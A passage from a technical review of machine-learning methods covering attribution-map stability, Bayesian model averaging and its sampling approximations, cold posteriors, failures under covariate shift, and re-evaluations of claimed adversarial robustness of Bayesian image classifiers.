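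Anani and colleagues compared 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs. At the level of input pixels, the input gradient, integrated gradients and most other methods that pass gradients back through the network had almost no certified pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation was the exception, with the second-highest share. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes, had the highest. Individual gradients vary so much under noise that hardly any pixel gets the same decision in three quarters of them, although the average of many gradients may be steady.

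All the methods had more certified pixels when applied to the network's last spatial layer, where maps are coarser. But a map with a high share of certified pixels can still be uninformative. In a second test, Anani and colleagues arranged four photographs of different classes in a grid and counted how many of the certified important pixels fell on the correct photograph. Gradient maps from the last layer had among the highest shares of certified pixels, but they did no better than chance on this test. They showed almost the same grid-like pattern for every image.

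In a third test, at the input level, deleting the certified pixels from relevance propagation and RISE caused the steepest drop in the network's confidence. Hooker and colleagues' objection applies, because nobody retrained the networks on the damaged images. Anani and colleagues suspect that such damage explains why deleting the grid-like patterns also caused steep drops.

### When to prefer stability and when to prefer fidelity

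Ye and Farnia recommend choosing according to the purpose of the map. Stability matters more when the aim is to learn something about the data. For example, researchers have used attribution maps to find regions of retinal photographs that relate to anaemia. If a region stands out in one network's map but disappears when the network is trained on other patients, the first map is poor evidence that the region relates to anaemia. A smoothed map is reasonable here even if it differs from each network's own gradient, but the ImageNet results suggest that smoothing alone will leave much of the disagreement between networks.

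Fidelity matters more when the aim is to debug one network. If the network has mislabelled a particular scan, the cause may be a narrow feature that only this network learned, and averaging over noise with a σ of 15% of the pixel range may erase that feature from the map. An engineer should start with the unsmoothed gradient or a small σ, then alter the highlighted pixels and see whether the label changes.

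The conflict disappears if the deployed system averages its scores over noise. The signed SmoothGrad map at the same σ then explains the deployed function, while the unsmoothed gradient lacks fidelity to it.

In other cases, a user can measure the trade-off before choosing σ by training two networks on separate halves of the data and computing maps from both at several noise levels, including zero. At each level, the overlap between the two networks' top pixels measures stability, and the cosine similarity between each network's smoothed and unsmoothed maps measures fidelity. If raising σ no longer increases the overlap, it only reduces fidelity.

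## Sampling networks from the posterior and averaging their predictions

Averaging over noise smooths a single trained network. Bayesian model averaging instead averages the predictions of networks with every possible weight setting, and a setting counts more if it was more plausible beforehand and if it fits the training data better.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The prior p(w) is a probability distribution over weight settings that the user chooses before training. The likelihood p(D|w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to all the correct labels in the training data D. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior,

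p(w|D) ∝ p(D|w) p(w),

and the prediction for a new input x is the average

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw.

Suppose only three networks are possible, and the new input is a photograph that may show a cat:

| Network | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Its probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2/7 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 3/7 | 0.3 |
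| C | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2/7 | 0.8 |

The products add up to 0.35, and dividing each by that sum gives the posterior. The averaged probability is (2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.8)/7 = 0.61, so the prediction is "cat". Network B, the most probable of the three, would predict "not cat" on its own.

Ordinary training looks for a network like B. The usual prior gives each weight a normal distribution with mean zero. The logarithm of this prior penalises squared weights, just as weight decay does, so training with weight decay searches for the single most probable setting of the weights, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution.

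A real network has millions of continuous weights, so nobody can compute the integral over all their possible settings. Practical methods instead average p(y|x, w) over a limited number of weight settings drawn from the posterior or an approximation to it.

### How each method draws its samples

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the network's weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape, where low ground means high posterior probability. In each round, the algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows its path in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point to correct for numerical error. In the long run, the particle visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

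Every step of HMC needs a gradient over the whole training set, so the method takes a huge amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, using 512 of Google's TPU chips. Each sample took 70,248 steps. They ran three separate chains of 290 samples each, which together took over 60 million passes through the data, while ordinary training takes a few hundred. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain and kept 720 in total.

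Stochastic-gradient samplers need less computation because they estimate each gradient from a small batch of examples and skip the accept-or-reject step, but both shortcuts bias the samples. The simplest of these samplers, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), adds a calibrated amount of random noise to every step of ordinary training.

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It picks a simple family of distributions q and finds the member closest to the posterior by maximising

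E_q[log p(D|w)] − KL(q‖p).

The first term measures how well networks drawn from q fit the data, and the second measures how far q is from the prior. The common mean-field version gives each weight an independent normal distribution, so training adjusts a mean and a standard deviation for every weight.

Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training, so each pass through the network drops a different random set of units. The user averages the outputs of many passes. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani showed how to interpret this as a form of variational inference.

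The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution whose mean is the weights of one trained network. Its covariance is the inverse of the curvature of the negative log posterior at those weights. For a single weight with curvature 100, the standard deviation is 1/√100 = 0.1. With 11 million weights, the full curvature matrix would have about 10¹⁴ entries, so users keep only its diagonal or some blocks.

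SWAG also fits a normal distribution, but to the path that training takes. It builds on stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which continues training from a good solution at a constant, fairly high learning rate, records the weights after each pass through the data, and averages them:

w_SWA = (w₁ + … + w_T)/T.

The constant learning rate in stochastic weight averaging (SWA) keeps the weights moving around a region of good solutions, and their average is closer to the centre of that region. SWA returns one network, so prediction takes no more compute than before. Averaging the weights is reasonable here because they all come from the same stretch of a single training run.

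Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, added a covariance to this mean. SWAG keeps a running average of each squared weight as well. If one weight takes the values 1.0, 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8, its mean is 1.0 and its mean square is 1.02, so its variance is 0.02. To capture how weights vary together, SWAG also stores the last K deviations from the running mean as the columns of a matrix D̂. A new network is then

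w = w_SWA + (1/√2) Σ^½ z₁ + (1/√(2(K − 1))) D̂ z₂,

where Σ is the diagonal matrix of variances and z₁ and z₂ are lists of standard normal numbers. The factors of one half are there because both terms contain the variance of each weight. If the network uses batch normalisation, which rescales activations by stored averages, those averages need recomputing for every sample.

One theory treats the steps of ordinary training as posterior samples, but Maddox and colleagues found that its assumptions fail for deep networks. They support SWAG empirically instead. In the directions that training explored, the posterior around a solution was close to Gaussian, and SWAG matched its shape well.

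A deep ensemble trains M networks separately and averages their predictions equally. Repulsive ensembles train the M networks together and add a term that pushes them apart, either in their weights or in their outputs. Pushing the outputs apart is more direct, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function.

| Method | Extra cost of training | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
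| HMC | Tens of thousands of passes through the data per sample | Regions that the chains never reach |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling | Hundreds to thousands of passes | Exactness, because of batch noise and finite steps |
| Mean-field variational inference | Two numbers to train per weight | Correlations between weights, and other solutions |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the network already uses dropout | Other solutions; the spread depends on the dropout rate |
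| Laplace approximation | One curvature calculation | Other solutions, and any shape that is not normal |
| SWAG | Some further passes, and K + 2 stored copies of the weights | Other solutions |
| Deep ensemble | M full training runs | Variation around each solution |

Most of these methods multiply the computation needed for each prediction by the number of samples. The exceptions are SWA and versions of the Laplace approximation that replace the network with a linear approximation and compute the spread of the output directly.

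### Is a deep ensemble a Bayesian average?

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that deep ensembles, which researchers long described as a rival to Bayesian methods, are one of the better ways to compute a Bayesian average. The goal is to estimate the integral of p(y|x, w) over the posterior accurately, and approximating the posterior itself is only a means to that. Two weight settings that compute nearly the same function add little more to the average than one. Samples around a single solution tend to be redundant for this reason, while networks from separate training runs end in different valleys of the loss and make different predictions.

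The variance formula for averages supports this. If the errors of networks from one valley have a correlation of 0.9, averaging any number of those networks' predictions removes at most 10% of the variance, compared with up to 70% at a correlation of 0.3.

Wilson and Izmailov first tested this on a regression problem small enough for 200 HMC chains to give a nearly exact answer. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that answer than mean-field variational inference, which was far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data. Adding networks to the ensemble quickly reduced its error, but drawing more samples in variational inference barely changed the error of that method.

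They then combined the two kinds of variety in MultiSWAG, which fits SWAG separately to several training runs and draws 20 networks from each. They compared it with deep ensembles on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths. MultiSWAG gave the correct labels higher probability than the ensembles did on heavily corrupted images, and on mildly corrupted ones when there were only a few training runs. It needs 20 times as many network evaluations per prediction. MultiSWA, which averages the outputs of one SWA network per run, takes the same amount of computation as an ordinary ensemble and also did better than one.

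One objection is that ensemble training doesn't ensure that solutions are sampled in proportion to their posterior probability. Wilson and Izmailov accept that the members are not posterior samples, but reply that the integral can be approximated accurately without them. Another objection is that a Bayesian average assumes one candidate model is right and converges on it as data accumulate, while some ensembles gain by combining models to represent a function that no single candidate could. They answer that deep ensembles also converge as data accumulate, because they retrain the same architecture on the same objective.

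The later HMC run provided a direct test on a realistic network. Izmailov and colleagues compared several methods with HMC on CIFAR-10, and measured accuracy on corrupted images too:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Same label as HMC (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 70.9 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 71.0 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 77.0 |
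| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 75.4 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 91.5 | 78.8 |

The ensemble matched HMC's labels as often as SGLD did and more often than variational inference, which supports Wilson and Izmailov's main claim. HMC's 94.0% is the agreement between one chain and the other two, so even averages over hundreds of near-exact samples disagreed on 6% of the labels. That is less than the 10.7% that Summers and Dinneen found between single networks, though they used a different architecture.

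The HMC results are evidence against the idea that an average has to span separate valleys. A single chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated valleys, yet two or three chains were only slightly better than one for the same total computation. The region around one solution must therefore contain very different functions, which HMC reaches but a normal distribution fitted to that solution mostly misses. When HMC takes too much computation, separate training runs are still the most dependable source of variety.

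### Cold posteriors

A more basic problem had already appeared. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled from an altered posterior,

p_T(w|D) ∝ (p(D|w) p(w))^(1/T),

where T is the temperature. T = 1 is the true posterior, and lower values give a "cold" posterior, which concentrates on the most probable networks. T = 0.1 is equivalent to counting every training example ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power. For the three networks above, the averaged probability of "cat" falls from 0.61 at T = 1 to 0.56 at T = 0.5 and 0.32 at T = 0.1, which is almost B's own answer.

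If the prior and likelihood are right, sampling at temperature T = 1 should give the best predictions on average. For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues found that the average at T = 1 predicted worse than a single network trained the ordinary way. The average predicted better than that network at temperatures below 0.1, down to 0.0001. For a text network that classified film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Earlier papers had often used cold posteriors (T < 1) without drawing attention to it, and one did so because of a coding mistake.

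They looked for the cause in the sampler, the likelihood and the prior. Their stochastic-gradient sampler agreed with HMC on small networks where T = 1 was optimal by construction, and changing the batch size did not remove the effect. The prior seemed a more likely cause, because networks drawn at random from a normal prior with variance 1 put nearly all CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes, which is an implausible assumption about photographs. But none of the other variances they tried removed the effect.

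Izmailov and colleagues disagreed. In their HMC runs, T = 1 beat ordinary training and deep ensembles on clean test data, and for the film reviews it was the most accurate temperature they tried. When they reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with Wenzel and colleagues' code, the cold posterior effect disappeared once they turned off data augmentation, the random flipping and cropping of training images. Augmented images carry more information than the likelihood accounts for, so some sharpening of the posterior may be a reasonable correction.

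Augmentation probably does not fully explain the cold posterior effect. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) cites work that built augmentation into the likelihood properly and still found the effect. The film-review network also had a clean likelihood, so its cold posterior must have another cause. The two groups used different samplers and priors for that network, with a prior variance of 1 in the first study and 1/40 in the second.

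Giving up augmentation also lowers accuracy. HMC reached 89.6% on CIFAR-10 without it, while Wenzel and colleagues' ordinary network reached 92.2% with it. The two networks differ in some details and the HMC run used fewer training images, but HMC's lead over ordinary training clearly depends on training both without augmentation, which is a standard technique.

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, found that the overestimate can occur even when nothing is wrong with the model. In one example, a linear model has two weights, each with prior variance 1, and ten training inputs that are all (1, 1) or (−1, −1), with noise of variance 1. The data determine the sum of the weights well but give no information about their difference. The exact posterior has variance 0.52 for each weight, with a strong negative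 correlation. Mean-field variational inference cannot represent this correlation and shrinks each variance to 1/11, or about 0.09.

The mean-field predictions are too uncertain near the training data, even though the approximation looks overconfident. At the input (1, 1), which resembles the training data, the exact variance of the prediction is 2/21 ≈ 0.10 and the mean-field variance is 2/11 ≈ 0.18. At (1, −1), which is unlike anything in the training data, the exact variance is 2 and the mean-field variance is still 0.18. Cooling the approximation to T = 0.52 corrects the first error but makes the second worse. Odgers and colleagues prove for linear regression that, with this kind of prior, the mean-field variance averaged over the training inputs is never below the exact one. This mechanism is plausible for deep networks but has not yet been proved for them.

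If approximating the posterior causes part of the cold posterior effect, the effect should vary with the approximation method. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested seven methods on three image datasets without data augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. Lowering the temperature helped mean-field methods a great deal, but repulsive ensembles that push weights apart hardly changed. The Laplace approximation gave mixed results.

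### Poor accuracy on corrupted inputs

In the HMC comparison, the method closest to the true posterior was the least accurate on corrupted images, at 70.9%. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why. In an extreme case, heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the HMC average got 44% right and a single ordinary network 69%, although HMC was more than 5 points better on clean images. Averaged over all corruptions and strengths, HMC and the single network were about equal, and the deep ensemble was 6 points ahead of both.

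In MNIST's images of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, stored as zero. The first-layer weights attached to these pixels are multiplied by zero during training, so they don't affect the predictions or the likelihood, and their posterior is the same as their prior. Each posterior sample therefore has random values for these weights, whereas weight decay drives them to zero in the MAP solution.

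Suppose there are 100 such pixels, the prior standard deviation is 0.3, and a corruption raises each pixel to 0.5. Each hidden unit then receives an extra random input with standard deviation 0.3 × 0.5 × √100 = 1.5. Averaging over many samples would cancel this input in a linear model, but a ReLU unit cuts off the negative values, so a unit that should output 0 outputs 0.6 on average. Using more samples only estimates that wrong value more precisely. The corrupted pixels have no effect on the MAP network.

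The same thing happens with any linear relation that holds throughout the training data. If two features are always equal in training, the data don't constrain the difference between their weights, so the prior alone determines it. That difference then affects the prediction for any input in which the features differ. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the image, the relevant relations are those within small patches.

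Izmailov and colleagues tested this on MNIST. In directions along which the training images barely vary, the sampled weights followed the prior almost exactly, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Noise in those directions damaged the Bayesian average but not the MAP network, while noise in the directions of greatest variation affected both about equally. The theory also fits how much different corruptions hurt the Bayesian average. Random noise breaks linear relations between pixels and did severe damage, whereas rotating or shifting a digit mostly preserves those relations and did little harm.

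Deep ensembles avoid this weakness because each member is approximately a MAP solution, and SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout avoid it because they stay close to one. Weight decay is mostly responsible. Without it, training leaves the unconstrained weights at their random initial values, so an ensemble trained that way could have the same weakness.

Izmailov and colleagues propose fixing this with a prior that uses the inputs but not the labels. For the first layer, they replace the usual prior covariance with αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs and ε is small, so the prior variance is only ε in any direction where the inputs never vary. With this prior, the HMC average became competitive with deep ensembles on most of the corruptions, though it still did worse than a single MAP network on images with altered contrast. Heavier-tailed priors did not solve the problem. A temperature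 of 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but worsened performance on brightness changes and stripes.

These experiments also complicate the finding by Odgers and colleagues that a warmer mean-field posterior is better on inputs unlike the training data. That work studied linear models that match the data, where the exact posterior is a good target. In a deep network, approximating the exact posterior more closely can move the model towards the failure just described. Deliberately altered inputs raise further questions because an attacker can choose the direction of the change.

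### Sampling at larger scale

Recent work has made sampling much faster, mainly by starting from networks that ordinary training has already found. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) reports speed-ups of up to ten times over the No-U-Turn Sampler, a self-tuning form of HMC, with predictions at least as good. Its sampler moves through weight space at constant speed, and the gradient changes only the direction of movement. Each step still needed the whole dataset.

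Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* by letting the noise from small batches supply the randomness. This noise is stronger for some weights than for others, which biases the samples, so they rescale each weight's gradient by its estimated noise. In larger networks, the sampler also moved into useless regions. To counter this, the final version tracks the numerical error of each step, undoes steps whose error is unusually large, and adjusts the step size.

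For an 11-million-weight network on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 90.0% for a deep ensemble to 91.4%, level with an older sampler that cycles its step size. For a 22-million-weight vision transformer on ten ImageNet classes, accuracy rose only from 76.9% to 77.3%, but the average penalty for giving the correct label a low probability fell from 1.50 to 1.20. The sampler starts from trained networks, so it adds to the compute needed to train them. Sommer and colleagues acknowledge a remaining bias in the samples, so these results show that sampling around several solutions is useful in practice, but are weaker evidence about the exact posterior. Their largest network is about a thousandth of the size of a mid-sized language model. Most Bayesian work on models of that larger size covers only a small set of added weights.

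Small networks can be hard to sample too. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted networks to 500 noisy points on a curve. Going from one hidden layer to six made HMC more than 15 times slower with ReLU units and 30 times slower with sigmoid units, which squash their input to between 0 and 1. HMC was usually the most accurate method for shallow networks, but its uncertainty ranges were too narrow, perhaps because the chains had not explored enough. Mean-field inference gave better uncertainty ranges with ReLU units, but with sigmoid units and a hidden layer of 1,000 or more, it returned the prior regardless of the data. Combining several variational fits came close to HMC's accuracy with much less computation.

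### Choosing a method, a number of samples, a prior and a temperature

The evidence favours a deep ensemble as the default for anyone who can train several networks. It did well on both clean and corrupted images and has few settings to get wrong. Cheng and colleagues compared methods and found that ensemble-like ones were the strongest overall and often matched or beat ordinary training, while mean-field inference was the weakest even at its best temperature. They recommend repulsive ensembles. They tuned every method on a limited budget, so small differences between methods may not hold elsewhere.

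With only one trained network, the options are SWAG, the Laplace approximation and dropout. SWAG needs further training, but the Laplace approximation does not. Maddox and colleagues report that SWAG gave correct labels higher probability than dropout or the Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. None of the three can measure how much predictions would change after retraining from another seed, because all their samples come from one run. If there is enough compute for several training runs but prediction must use little compute, SWA within each run improves the ensemble without adding networks.

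The number of samples needed depends on how much the networks disagree and how close the inputs are to a class boundary. Successive samples from one chain resemble each other, so more of them are needed than if they were independent. One way to test whether there are enough samples is to build two averages from separate training runs or chains and count the inputs they label differently. If doubling the number of samples no longer lowers that count, the remaining disagreement comes from inputs near a boundary or from a sampler that explores too little.

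The family of the prior seems to matter little. Cheng and colleagues tried four, from the normal distribution to the very heavy-tailed Cauchy, and each method gave nearly the same results with all of them. With HMC on the film reviews, three priors gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%. Earlier work with stochastic-gradient samplers found gains from heavy-tailed priors, so the family may matter more when the sampling is more accurate. The variance needs some care because too small a value constrains the weights too much, but Izmailov and colleagues found a wide range that worked. If inputs may be corrupted in use, it is more important to remove features that never vary and to narrow the prior in directions the data don't constrain.

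Temperature is worth tuning before the prior, on validation data held out from training. Accuracy alone is a poor guide because it doesn't measure the quality of the predicted probabilities. Cheng and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy, and they blame this for a spike in the Laplace approximation's log-likelihood results. The validation set should also include the kinds of corruption expected in use, since the same cold posterior improved results under noise but worsened them under brightness changes. A very low best temperature is a warning sign, because the average then predicts best when it hardly averages over the posterior at all. The likely causes are a poor approximation, a poor prior or data augmentation that wasn't accounted for.

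## Testing whether posterior averaging resists adversarial inputs

Most adversarial inputs come from following a gradient. The attacker computes how the loss, usually minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability, changes with each pixel, and moves every pixel in the direction that raises it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step,

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇L(x)),

where the radius ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and keeps every pixel within ε of its original value.

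Both attacks need a nonzero gradient. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argued that averaging over the posterior cancels this gradient. They reported robust accuracy of up to 97%, but a re-evaluation four years later measured 2%.

### Why the gradients should cancel

The argument has four steps:

1. Real inputs lie on a thin surface inside the space of all possible inputs. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are always black, so no training image extends in the direction of a brighter corner.
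2. Training fixes the network only on that surface. With unlimited data, unlimited width and full convergence, the loss is zero everywhere on it. The loss then has no slope along the surface, so any gradient must point straight off it.
3. The slope off the surface is arbitrary. If one network fits the data perfectly and has slope v at x, another network fits equally well and has slope −v. To construct it, add a function that is zero on the surface and reverses the slope at x. A wide enough network can represent the sum.
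4. The two networks have the same likelihood, and an uninformative prior (uniform, or a very wide normal distribution) does not favour either. They therefore get equal posterior weight, and v and −v cancel in the average.

The argument also requires samples from the true posterior. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that no real network reaches this limit and that they cannot rigorously tell how close one comes. They expect no protection from an ensemble trained on resampled data, because resampling varies the networks along the surface instead of off it.

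Pairing each network with one of opposite slope proves that the average slope is zero only if the posterior puts as much probability on slope −v as on slope v, counting all the weight settings that produce each. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore describe the 2020 result as a conjecture. They prove it for infinitely wide networks with independent normal priors, when the data lie on a flat surface through the origin.

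The proof uses the fact that such a network is equivalent to a Gaussian process, whose mean prediction is a weighted sum over the training inputs, Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ). The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. In the simplest case it depends only on the dot product, so K = g(x·xᵢ). If x moves in a direction v, the mean prediction changes at the rate

Σ αᵢ g′(x·xᵢ)(v·xᵢ).

When v points straight off the surface, it is perpendicular to every training input, so every v·xᵢ is zero and so is the sum. This holds for any amount of data, but only for the mean. The individual networks still have slopes off the surface. Photographs don't lie on a flat surface, but Bortolussi and colleagues expect the slopes to approximately cancel if the surface is nearly flat around each input.

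A small experiment supports the mechanism. The networks had two inputs, and all the data lay on the line x₁ = x₂. With 16 hidden units, the average slope off the line was 0.056 for HMC and 0.43 for ordinary training. With 512 hidden units, it was 0.013 for HMC and 0.12 for ordinary training. The slope along the line stayed near 1.2 for HMC, so the averaged network still followed the data.

### What a zero gradient leaves open

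A zero loss gradient doesn't guarantee robustness, because a gradient describes only infinitesimal changes to the input and an attacker can make finite ones. For example, the squared-error loss (f(x) − y)² has gradient 2(f(x) − y)∇f(x), which is zero whenever f(x) = y. If a zero loss gradient were enough, any single network that fits an input perfectly would be robust there without averaging. The theorem by Bortolussi and colleagues avoids this problem with perfect fits because it concerns the gradient of the output instead of the loss.

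The mean output can also be flat at a point and change a short distance away. Suppose each posterior sample computes ReLU(1 + wt), where t is the distance off the surface and w is a standard normal weight that the data do not constrain. On the surface, every network outputs 1. Their slopes there are the values of w, which average to zero. Further out, the ReLU cuts off the negative outputs and the mean rises:

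| Distance t | Mean output | Slope of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 0.39 |

If the label changes once the mean output passes 1.2, a move of about 1.4 is enough to change it. An attack that starts at t = 0 has no slope to follow, but a random start that lands at t = 1 gives it a clear one. Many PGD implementations begin with such a random step.

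The proof allows the mean gradient to reappear as soon as the input leaves the surface. The kernel of a fully connected network also depends on x·x, which changes at the rate 2v·x, and this rate is zero on the surface and nonzero off it. The earlier results on corrupted images show that real networks can go wrong off the surface, because weights that the data do not constrain start to affect the output. These unconstrained weights also make the gradients cancel on the surface.

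An attacker also has only a finite number of samples. Even if the true mean gradient is zero, the average of 250 independent gradients will be about a sixteenth as long as a single one. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry, so a short gradient moves the image as far as a long one. But if the true mean is zero, the signs are random, and FGSM should do about as well as random noise of the same size.

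### Robust accuracy before and after the re-evaluation

Carbone and colleagues compared FGSM and PGD with exactly that kind of noise, which shifts each pixel up or down by ε at random. They used 500 test images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 250 posterior samples, 15 PGD steps and ε = 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1. These are the percentages of images that the networks still classified correctly:

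| Data and method | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

Random noise lowered accuracy more than either gradient attack in three of the four rows. This is better evidence that the attacks were not working than that the gradients vanish, which is how Carbone and colleagues interpreted it. An attacker can use random noise, so the robust accuracy of the first network is at most 85.0%, regardless of the PGD result. Vanishing gradients would make FGSM about as effective as random noise, but here it was 11 points less effective. In the last row, PGD also lowered accuracy less than FGSM, although it takes 15 steps instead of one.

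Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the published code, found three errors in the attack, corrected them and ran it again with 40 PGD steps. The results on MNIST, in percent, were:

| Method | Clean images | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.89 | 96.0 | 11.62 | 97.0 | 2.19 |
| Variational inference | 97.35 | 93.6 | 51.45 | 93.8 | 0.07 |

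The corrections do not account for the whole drop. Feng and colleagues used a radius of ε = 0.3, the usual setting for MNIST, whereas the original experiment used 0.1, and they took more steps. A larger radius lowers robust accuracy even if the code is correct. The table therefore shows that these networks are not robust at the standard radius, but it does not show how they would perform under a corrected attack at 0.1.

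The original PGD attack on another defence, a 2021 method that regularises Bayesian networks, used a single randomly drawn network at each step and took steps thousands of times larger than the allowed change. Correcting the attack lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 11.4% to 4.2% at ε = 0.16 and from 3.6% to 0.04% at ε = 0.3.

Feng and colleagues dispute the 2020 paper's experiments but not its theorem. They accept the analysis in the infinite limit but do not think it explains how real networks behave.

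### Three errors in the attack

The deployed system averages the networks' probabilities and then picks a label, so an attack on it should raise the loss of the averaged prediction. The original code instead averaged the gradients of the individual losses, which raises the average of those losses.

Suppose ten networks each assign a probability of 0.9 to the correct one of two labels. One change to the image lowers that probability to 10⁻⁹ in a single network and leaves the others alone. Another lowers it to 0.4 in all ten. The average of the networks' losses is 2.17 after the first change and 0.92 after the second, so an attacker maximizing that average would choose the first. But the averaged probability would still be 0.81, and the predicted label would not change. The loss of the averaged prediction is 0.21 after the first change and 0.92 after the second, so an attacker maximizing that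 loss would choose the second, which does change the label.

**Applying softmax twice.** Softmax turns a network's scores into probabilities. Standard attack software takes raw scores and applies softmax itself, but code for Bayesian networks usually outputs averaged probabilities, so the software applies softmax to numbers that are already probabilities. With ten classes, a prediction of 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others becomes 0.23 for the correct label and 0.085 for each of the others. The loss can then only vary between 1.46 and 2.46, however wrong the network is, whereas the proper loss has no upper limit. This flattens the loss and weakens the attack.

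These networks produced very large scores. If the correct label's score is 200 higher than the runner-up's, the runner-up's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to store. The computer rounds the probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, so the gradient through the softmax becomes zero. FGSM uses the sign of the gradient, which is then also zero, so it returns the image unchanged. This would explain how a gradient attack can do less damage than random noise.

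Feng and colleagues corrected the overflow by dividing the scores by 100 while computing the attack. This reduces a gap of 200 to 2, which gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 and a usable gradient. They then tested the altered images on the original network, without the division, so the errors they counted are the network's own.

### Bayesian networks beside ordinary ones

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks with four Bayesian methods. One of them, function-space variational inference, fits a distribution over a network's outputs instead of its weights. Each prediction averaged 100 posterior samples, but the attacker used only 10 per step. The table gives robust accuracy under 40-step PGD, in percent. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks have four layers, and the CIFAR-10 ones are 18-layer ResNets:

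| Method | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.6 | 6.7 | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.5 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.6 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Function-space variational inference | 0.6 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary network | 1.1 | 8.0 | 4.7 |

None of the Bayesian methods had a meaningful advantage, and on the two simpler datasets the ordinary network did slightly better than all of them. All the networks classified 92% to 99% of clean images correctly. Under FGSM, accuracy on MNIST ranged from 2.6% for mean-field inference to 41.9% for function-space inference, with the ordinary network at 37.2%. Function-space inference lost this advantage under PGD, so testing only with FGSM could wrongly suggest that it adds some robustness.

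At such large radii almost any undefended network fails, which could hide a real difference. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at smaller radii and varied the prior, learning rate, weight decay and length of training. Robust accuracy depended heavily on these settings and on the random seed, and the Bayesian networks were not clearly better.

The HMC results provide little evidence about the exact posterior. Feng and colleagues trained on 10,000 images and took 20 steps per sample, after discarding 100 samples. Carbone and colleagues took 10 steps per sample for the networks in their attack table. By comparison, the large CIFAR-10 run by Izmailov and colleagues needed about 70,000 steps per sample. Feng and colleagues leave open whether larger networks with well-sampled posteriors would be more robust.

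Bortolussi and colleagues continue to report an advantage. In the 2022 preprint of their article, the attack radius is again 0.1 on MNIST, and the figures are percentages of test images that withstood the attack:

| Training method on MNIST | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.4 | 37.6 | 33.4 |
| Variational inference | 97.4 | 62.3 | 50.8 |
| HMC | 91.4 | 87.6 | 86.4 |

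The figure for variational inference is far below the 93.8% reported in 2020 at the same radius, though the networks may differ. The attacks still average the gradients of the individual losses, so the Bayesian networks' lead could partly come from a weak attack. The final version, which the journal accepted in March 2024, does not respond to Feng and colleagues.

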